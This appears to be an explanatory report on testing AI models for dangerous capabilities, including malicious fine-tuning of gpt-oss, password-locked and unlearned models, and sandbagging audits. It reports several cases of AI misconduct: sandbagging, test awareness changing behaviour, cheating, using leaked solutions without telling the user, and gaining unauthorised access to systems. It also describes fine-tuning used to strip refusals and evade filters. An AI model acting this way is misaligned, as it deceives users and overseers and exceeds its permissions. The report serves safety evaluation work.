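On the multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues found that the modified model scored one point higher than o3, but they used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version, o3 scored higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap between the two models as 1.2 points. A difference of about a point in either direction is best treated as a tie.

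The model did well on knowledge but worse at finding out why an experiment had failed. Someone trying to make a weapon would need both, so the weak results on laboratory procedures were important evidence that the model was below the High threshold. TroubleshootingBench is especially useful because experts wrote it from procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

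SecureBio and OpenAI also ran four other biology tests, and the results were closer. On average, modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In a wider assessment that included red-teaming, SecureBio still found modified gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. The overall conclusion that modified gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore seems right, but the margin was small.

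On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open-weight models both before and after modification.

The researchers did not fine-tune those rivals or give them the same tools. An attacker could have done both, so the rivals could probably have been made more dangerous than their scores suggest. The study is therefore more likely to overstate the danger gpt-oss added than to understate it.

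If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can argue that its release adds little risk, while the best available model gets steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

#### Could an attacker restore filtered knowledge?

OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and reduced the amount of other biology. An attacker might try to put this knowledge back.

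Wallace and colleagues estimated how much that would help by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability but no such reduction. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. The reduction seems to have had little effect, so an attacker might not gain much by reversing it.

Other researchers have found that filtering training data can do more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning than standard post-training methods did. This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding, since OpenAI only roughly halved several of its biology datasets and compared the models' existing knowledge, not how quickly they could learn.

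#### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. On the main test, a set of professional-level challenges from hacking competitions, the modified model improved by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored three points below o3. No model completed an operation from start to finish in any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

The researchers tried several other ways to improve the results, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code in private, but someone breaking into a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

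The gains were small for two reasons. The released model had never refused these cyber tests, so removing its refusals unlocked nothing. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

This limits what we can conclude from the result about the future. More training on hacking may not fix poor time management, but better agent software might, and the study used fairly simple software. The small gain shows that this kind of fine-tuning didn't help much in 2025, but it doesn't show that the model was close to its limit.

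#### What the outside reviewers said

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent. For example, it added the new troubleshooting test and reported refusals separately from real failures.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and says OpenAI implemented eight of them. It could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. The early results it received were for o4-mini, not gpt-oss.

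METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA. Of the four biology tests that OpenAI used before it added TroubleshootingBench, this was the only one on which o3 had not beaten the expert benchmark. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore have decided its rating. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High in biology. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how close o3 was to High, so the value of the comparison depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3.

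OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then get a more capable model without the start-up intending any harm.

#### How the result affected the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They do not present their scores as decisive on their own, because OpenAI also considers threat scenarios, safeguards and other evidence.

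The threshold was close. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. o3 was among the most capable models available when OpenAI ran the study, but in September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. A developer would learn very little from finding that its new open-weight model is more capable than o3. It would need either a newer model for comparison or a threshold it can test directly.

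#### Has anyone repeated it?

No developer seems to have published a comparable test since, but the idea has gained support. The Singapore Consensus says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate that harm rigorously.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls such tests "a necessary step for open-weight release". Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.ai, one of the five companies that had reported nothing about their test methods in the 2025 comparison.

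Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through the company's servers, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't say whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. Staged release gives a developer time to run such a test and act on a bad result before the weights are public.

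### Checking the method with hidden abilities

If a model still fails after fine-tuning, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the fine-tuning failed to bring it out. Researchers study this problem by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it. These experiments also help them prepare for sandbagging.

#### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that ability they had recovered.

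Most of the models had about 7 billion weights. Their hidden abilities were programming, mathematics, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because an answer like "B" gives the model little to learn from.

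Training on one type of maths problem also restored performance on the others. This often worked even when the researchers had locked different types with different passwords. That helps testers, who can't collect examples of every dangerous task.

But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the subjects they had locked. A developer that fine-tunes a model only on harmless chemistry may therefore fail to bring out a hidden ability in dangerous chemistry.

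Recovery also failed in other cases:

- When the examples came from a weaker model, performance rose above that model's level but often stayed well below the true ability. Adding more examples didn't close the gap.
- When the models learned to explain mistakes in code from reference answers, they never got back to their full level. They had originally learned the skill by another method, and may have been unable to imitate the reference answers well.
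- When the researchers had no examples and could only reward correct answers, the method recovered most of the ability in programming. In maths it did much worse, because the locked model so rarely produced a correct answer that there was little to reward.

The Claude 3 tests are open to doubt because they may have used weak examples. If an earlier Claude model wrote the demonstrations, Claude 3 may have learned to perform closer to that model's level than to its own. The problem gets worse as models overtake people, because human experts can't write demonstrations of a skill that exceeds their own. Testers would then have to rely on rewards, which work only if the model sometimes succeeds and the testers can recognise when it does.

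Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock after the main training, which might have made their models too easy to unlock. To check, they ran a toy experiment in which they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but they could still be unlocked.

Hidden abilities in real models might be harder to find than those in the experiments. A password is a simple trigger, and the researchers had trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. The experiments also covered only abilities the models already had, so they don't show how much an attacker could add with new training.

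#### The Elicitation Game and a 2026 follow-up

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover by adding "circuit breaking" to password-locked models. Circuit breaking changes both a model's internal activity and its answers when the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, better prompts could still recover the ability, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it works) could not. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Testers who had relied on prompts would have judged the model correctly on the multiple-choice questions but badly underestimated it at programming.

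*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests another approach on both kinds of locked model. The approach is to look for the internal components that behave differently when a model is hiding an ability, then intervene on them.

To find those components, testers need to compare the model when it hides the ability with the model when it doesn't. The method is meant for testers who don't know the password, so the researchers instead draw out the ability by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. This recovers part of the ability without any demonstrations or training, which is enough to start the comparison. The approach could help when testers have no good examples to train on.

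### Recovering knowledge that developers tried to remove

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process researchers call unlearning. If it works, the model no longer contains that knowledge for an attacker to unlock.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge with potential for misuse from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They studied 65 resulting versions and tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five attacks used only the model's input, while the other six, called "tampering" attacks, changed its weights or internal activity.

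The table gives results for the original model and four of the unlearning methods. The scores are the share of multiple-choice questions the model got right, and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Version | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
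| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Che and colleagues rated representation rerouting as the best method overall. A tester using only input attacks would have found a score of 0.28 and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 0.66, recovering about 91% of what the model had lost, so the method had apparently mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

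TAR resisted tampering best, but it had damaged the model, whose score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12. A developer could hardly sell such a model, and its resistance to tampering is less impressive if there is little ability left to recover.

For the methods that left the model usable, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points within just 16 training steps. Tampering also took less compute than the best input attacks. A developer that already has the weights therefore can't easily argue that such tests are too expensive, although full malicious fine-tuning costs far more.

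Developers have still released open-weight models without reporting such tests. Che and colleagues cite Llama 2 and Llama 3, for which Meta described red-teaming but apparently no tests that involved tampering with the models.

### Does tampering give a cautious estimate?

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests can also help developers of closed models, whose users can't change the weights. Testers could subject a model to stronger attacks than its users can make, just as engineers design buildings to carry more weight than they expect in use. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out a dangerous ability, a prompt that someone invents later probably won't either.

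The results mostly support this. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. Che and colleagues then tried an attack that most of the research team had no access to, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The different attacks also tended to succeed on the same models, which suggests that they exploit related weaknesses. Adding tampering results to the results of other input attacks modestly improved predictions of how a model would do against its worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

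On five of the 65 models (nearly 8%), the institute's attack did better than fine-tuning. A developer with one model can't know in advance whether that model is an exception. All 65 also came from the same small Llama model, so the figures may not hold for a frontier model with a different design.

#### When the attacker can fine-tune too

The argument is weaker for open-weight models. Having the weights gives testers an advantage over people who can only write prompts, but attackers can download an open-weight model and get the same access. The testers' estimate is therefore cautious only if they put in at least as much effort as later attackers will.

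Tests of unlearning show how much the number of fine-tuning steps matters. In experiments by Che and colleagues, nine fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps each, and only one raised TAR's score by more than ten points. But according to the Singapore Consensus, even state-of-the-art tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps. A tester who stopped at 16 steps could therefore call a model robust when an attacker could break it by continuing for several hundred more.

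Results also depend on the tester's skill. Fine-tuning with badly chosen settings can fail where a better attempt would succeed, which can make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are. The *TamperBench* toolkit from Hossain and colleagues therefore tries many settings for each combination of attack and model. It also gives testers a shared set of attacks, which makes it harder for a developer to choose only those its model's safeguards can withstand.

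Developers also need to decide which attackers to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on existing tools and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain all of its weights and build agent software
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

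Ordinary users can download copies of an open-weight model that a professional team has modified. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging such a model by what a well-resourced actor, rather than a typical user, could get out of it, even if few well-resourced actors have bad intentions.

By this standard, the gpt-oss study was cautious in some ways. OpenAI had better training methods than almost any attacker, knew the model well and assumed a budget of at least $1 million. But the study wasn't cautious in assuming that the attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, which leaves out the strongest actors. Wallace and colleagues also give reasons they may have fallen short of the maximum, such as using small training sets and simple tools and not trying to restore the filtered knowledge through further pre-training.

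Attackers also have more time than OpenAI, which had to finish before its release date. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can still work on it with the tools and data of 2026. The study is probably a cautious estimate of what a typical attacker could have done in August 2025, but a less reliable guide to what a patient, well-funded one could do now.

Tampering tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues say the tests provide "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract, which is too strong if it means that no attacker could do better. Developers can still use the results as a working estimate if they state the budget, skill, data and time they assumed and leave a margin for attackers who have more.

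## Can a test show that a dangerous capability is absent?

No test can show for certain that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it too few tries, used poor software or chosen a task unlike the one an attacker would face.

Developers still rely on a model's failures in testing when they decide whether to release it. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for novel weapons mainly because of the model's weaknesses, and OpenAI published gpt-oss after a modified version of it fell short on laboratory procedures. The strength of this evidence depends on how many failures there were and how the testers obtained them.

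### How many failures are enough?

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice computer 20 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is about 5% when p is 14%. The testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. They can't rule out 10%, because a model with that success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

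If a model fails all n runs of a test, the highest success rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large. Getting that rate down to 1% takes about 300 runs with no successes.

Even a 1% chance of success per try may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

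| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10% |

A developer can run an automated test 3,000 times if it is willing to pay for it, but it can't repeat an exercise with people that often. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, for example, had five teams. If five teams all failed at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

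The chance that the true rate is below the limit depends on what the testers already knew as well as on the test results, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If the model also fails much easier tasks, the 20 failures probably reflect its ability accurately. If the previous model succeeded half the time, the failures more likely mean that something is wrong with the test.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

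These calculations assume that every run is independent and has the same chance of success, that the grader recognises a success, and that the test resembles what an attacker would do. Real tests often break all of these assumptions.

A model that succeeds in 1% of runs across 100 different tasks might have a 1% chance on each task, or it might always succeed on one task and never on the others. In the first case, an attacker who tries any task 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, retrying a task makes no difference. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the task that always works, so testers learn more from many different tasks than from many runs of the same task. If 20 runs all fail because the test computer lacks a program the model needs, testers learn no more from them than from a single run.

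The attacker also has to recognize which attempt succeeded. This is easy in hacking, because a working attack gets the attacker into the system. Someone with 100 plans for a biological weapon, one of which would work, would need a lot of laboratory work to identify it. The 63% figure is therefore more realistic for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. It may be too low for cyberattacks, because attackers can learn from each failure.

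On long tasks, a model can also score zero even though a modest improvement would let it succeed some of the time. If a task has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, it will complete the whole task about 0.1% of the time, and 300 runs will probably show no success. A later model with an 80% chance per step will succeed about 11% of the time, and one with a 90% chance will succeed about 35% of the time. Testers can anticipate this jump if they record how many steps the model completes.

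Some events are too rare for an ordinary test to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three such cases in about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), or roughly one per 47,000. At that rate, a test with 300 runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing such a case.

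The search had also missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The rate therefore can't be generalized to other settings, and a correctly configured test would not have produced these incidents.

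### Errors inside the test

The EU's Code of Practice requires tests to have internal validity, meaning that they are accurate under the test conditions. Samwald and colleagues suggest that a provider might demonstrate this with a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of what the model did. But even a test with thousands of runs can give a score that is too low.

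A test can understate what a model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. In the biology and rare-earths exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems. According to the system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, these came from particular products and the use of tools, and were not necessarily due to the model's ability. An attacker with better software might not have had them.

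Outside evaluators are especially short of time to find and fix such problems. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half of what the Code suggests for most evaluations. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If Anthropic had failed to elicit the model's full ability, METR could easily have underestimated it too.

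If a model saw a test's answers during training, its score will usually be too high. This can give false reassurance when developers compare models, even though overstating a dangerous capability seems safer than understating it. Suppose last year's model had seen the answers and scored 80%, while this year's has not and scores 75%. The new model looks weaker but may be far more capable. A provider could make this mistake when using the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models.

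The Code suggests that developers respect canary strings, which are unique markers that test-makers put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. But answers can also leak inside the test itself, and a high score doesn't prove an ability if the model used a leaked answer. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files, the model used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

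A test can't show which model is the most capable once several score near the top. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that several familiar benchmarks have reached this point, which makes small differences in scores hard to interpret. A developer might then conclude that a new model is no more dangerous than the last because both scored 98%.

Small differences between models' scores can also depend on details of the test. On the old version of the virology exam that Anthropic uses, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56. On an updated version, Mythos 5 led 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and all the scores are far above the human experts' average. The exam can still show that a model knows a lot of virology, but it is a poor way to tell whether the next model is more dangerous.

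### Differences between the test and a real attack

Samwald and colleagues suggest that providers show that a result holds outside the test (external validity) by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world.

Differences between a test and real conditions can make a score too high or too low. A practice network with no security staff makes an attack easier than it would be in real life. A two-hour limit makes it harder, because a real attacker may have months, a team of people and several models to combine. Testers can't assume that these errors cancel out.

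Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable in biology and chemistry than Mythos 5, but biology specialists who had tested both models rated the new one as equal or worse. To decide which evidence deserves more weight, the company has to judge which test is closer to a real weapons project, and repeating either test wouldn't answer that question.

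The Code also requires reproducibility, which helps expose lucky results and careless mistakes. But repeating a test also repeats any flaw in its setup. If the test computer lacks a program the model needs, the model will fail whoever runs the test. A low score that other researchers reproduce is therefore good evidence of how the model performs on that test, but not necessarily of the model's limits.

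### Can testers catch a sandbagging model?

If a model were sandbagging, its score would be too low, and more runs wouldn't fix this because they wouldn't be independent attempts at the task. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise to see whether testers could detect sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared two models trained to underperform on certain tests and three harmless decoys. A second team had to work out which were which.

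In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labeling all three decoys as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They got two of the five right, still slightly worse than guessing.

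Training did much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks, or training a model only to stop refusing, did not work reliably. But the single example sometimes raised the decoys' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This may not matter much for a release decision. If a model scores 20% before such training and 70% after it, the developer should plan for a model that can score 70%, whatever the reason for the first result. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives a reason to detect sandbagging anyway, since it could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

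The exercise had only one team of testers and two sandbagging models, both based on the same Llama model, and the sandbagging was artificial. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than one that has to reason about underperforming, because its written reasoning won't reveal the sandbagging. It may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. So the poor detection results and the good training results might not carry over to real cases.

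The training method is also limited in practice because it needs a correct example, which is easy to provide for a multiple-choice question but not for an open-ended project that no one has safely completed. Testers also need permission to train the model, which companies often don't give outsiders. And a developer testing its own new model doesn't know the right answer, as the people running this exercise did and as researchers did when they recovered hidden abilities by fine-tuning.

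### What system cards disclose about test awareness

A model can also recognise that it is in a test without deliberately failing. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the speeds it records are a poor guide to how fast they drive elsewhere. Test awareness creates the same kind of measurement problem, and Anthropic's system cards from 2026 report several measures of it:

- **April, Claude Mythos Preview.** The model remarked on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card. Anthropic attributed this more to an increase in refusals and a change in how the model worded them than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.
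- **June, Claude Sonnet 5.** Anthropic reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models.
- **September, Claude Mythos 5.1.** Such remarks were about as common as in previous models.
- **November, Claude Mythos 5.2.** Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the simulated conversations, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

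The November figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that quotes the card. It mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If 43% of conversations were affected, the results are still useful provided the model would have behaved almost identically in real use, but not if it would have behaved much worse.

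A model that thinks a test environment is fake can look either better or worse than it would in real use. When Anthropic examined worrying transcripts, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, one pattern it found was the model knowingly failing a test of its refusals because it thought the environment was fake. This made the model look worse than it might have been in real use.

A simple way to measure the effect is to run the same test with and without telling the model that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

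All these results concern behaviour, such as cheating or refusing, and don't show that a model hid a dangerous ability. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring because the company could read the model's reasoning, which did not help the testers in the UK exercise. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Running dangerous-capability tests with and without signs that the model is being tested would give more direct evidence of whether it hides dangerous abilities.

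### Safety margins

If a test may underestimate what a model can do, a developer can act before the score reaches the threshold. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a cyber test. Its new model scores 50%, but after the company released earlier models, users raised those models' scores by 15 points with better software. The same gain would bring the new model to 65%, so the company should apply the stronger safeguards now.

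The Code allows for this reasoning, since it gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what a safety margin should reflect. A company that tracks how accurate its earlier estimates were can base its margin on evidence instead of picking a number that feels cautious.

But past errors may not predict the next one well. A new training technique could add 40 points instead of 15. In the ten-step example above, a model that scored zero needed only a moderate improvement to become useful to an attacker. A margin also has to be measured from a stated limit. If the company doesn't state one, as with Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, outsiders can't tell how much margin is left.

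Companies can also leave a margin in their safeguards. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. This protects against some errors in the capability tests, because the filters may stop an attacker even if the model is more capable than it appeared in testing. Such a margin does little for open-weight models, which people can run without the filters.

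### Forecasting from smaller models

Developers can also predict what a model should be able to do and compare the prediction with the test result. They train a series of smaller models, plot their scores against the computing power used, and extend the line to the larger model. The Code calls such a relationship between resources and performance a scaling law.

Developers can spot a suspiciously low score by comparing it with a forecast based on smaller models. If the smaller models scored 20%, 30% and 40%, and the forecast for the large one is 50%, a result of 15% is a reason to look for software bugs, refusals or sandbagging. In a related check, Anthropic bases its final decision on both the finished model's results and the trends it saw in earlier versions during training.

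Forecasts also give a developer time to prepare. Signatories of the Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions.

Forecasts are least reliable when an ability appears suddenly, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its case on misalignment. Even without a sudden jump, progress can be fast enough to make a test result badly outdated within two years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

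Errors in the data can also carry over into a forecast. If testers used the same poor software for every small model, the scores and the prediction based on them will be too low. The large model's score will then match the prediction if it is tested with the same software, which makes the error harder to notice.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Instead of relying on one low score, the developer breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a biology model, it might claim that:

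1. the model gives novices little help with the hardest steps in making a weapon
2. the tests drew out at least as much ability as a likely attacker could
3. filters would block most of the dangerous requests
4. the company would notice and stop anyone who got past the filters.

A low test score supports the first claim only if the second is true. If both are wrong, the protections described in the last two may still prevent harm. Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer see which claims depend on a doubtful test and what else protects the public if that test is wrong.

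Anthropic's August risk report resembles a safety case. It uses eight main claims, several with subclaims, to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. The report also claims that existing protections would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. It lists ways the argument could fail, including stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and more widespread test awareness.

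The justification for release that the Code requires is similar. A provider might have to reconsider it if someone found a reliable way around its filters.

Safety cases are hard to put numbers on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that an attacker gets past the filters, and a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attacker. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But someone skilled enough to get past the filters may also know how to avoid the monitoring. If every attacker who does the first also does the second, the chance of all three is 1%. Developers rarely have good evidence about how closely such failures are linked.

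A safety case can also miss a danger nobody thought of. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its threat modelling, or imagining how harm could happen, is sufficient. Testing the model can't establish this, because testers can only test for dangers someone has already imagined.

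## Who answers for a model that someone else has modified?

The original developer usually answers for a modified model, if anyone does. The laws make a company responsible for modifying someone else's model only if it does a very large amount of further training, yet removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars. The developer therefore has to allow for cheap modifications in its own tests. Its options for dealing with them after release depend on who holds the weights.

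### What the developer still controls

| | Weights kept by the company | Fine-tuning sold as a service | Weights released to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can change | Prompts, tools and surrounding software | The same, plus the weights, but only through the company's servers | Everything |
| What the developer can do after release | Filter, monitor, update or withdraw the model | The same, plus screen customers' data and test their copies | Almost nothing |
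| What it needs to test | The model with and without its safeguards, using the best available tools | The same, plus the data screening and the fine-tuned copies | The most dangerous version a capable attacker could make |

If someone finds a way around a filter, a company that keeps its model's weights private can fix the filter for every user at once. It still needs to know what the model can do without refusals, because a jailbreak or a theft of the weights could expose those abilities. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required protection against unsafe modification even by "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled attackers with significant resources.

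When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, it runs the training but the customer chooses the data, so each knows only part of what happened. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a customer might weaken a model's safeguards without realising it, and may be unable to fix the problem without access to the weights. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of their data and the filters. The company therefore needs to test the fine-tuned models as well as screen the data. It would have to automate much of this work, since the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for customising OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023.

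Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't filter requests, see how people use the model or recall the copies. It can attach conditions to the licence, but a criminal will ignore them. All its precautions have to come before release, which is why OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could before publishing the model.

### Where responsibility passes to the modifier

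#### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a covered model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become a developer, with the same duties, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Only the company's own fine-tuning would have counted toward these thresholds, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

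Below that level, supporters of SB 1047 understood the original developer to be responsible. Mowshowitz, one of those supporters, says this in *Guide to SB 1047* and applies the same rule to open-weight and closed models.

The bill's wording doesn't quite support this. The legislature's text and the AGORA archive's text both define a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This definition leaves out fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million, and those that also exceed the computing limit would be neither derivatives nor new covered models.

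This looks like a drafting mistake. In June 2024 the definition had only the compute limit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The August amendments added the cost figure. The legal blog Inside Global Tech misread the clause, describing it as covering fine-tuning with "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, the opposite of what the bill says.

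The mistake might not have helped a developer much in court. The bill also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled", which arguably includes harm done with a model that an attacker can make dangerous for $200. The developer also could not have used its licence to pass the liability on to its users, because the bill made such contract terms void.

The cost threshold would have become more important as computing got cheaper. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. After that, a company could have gone well past the compute threshold without becoming a developer. The state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

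#### SB 53

SB 53 has no rule for passing responsibility to someone who modifies a model. It counts a developer's own later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, and it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power to train the model. On the most natural reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has no duties unless its own training exceeds the threshold.

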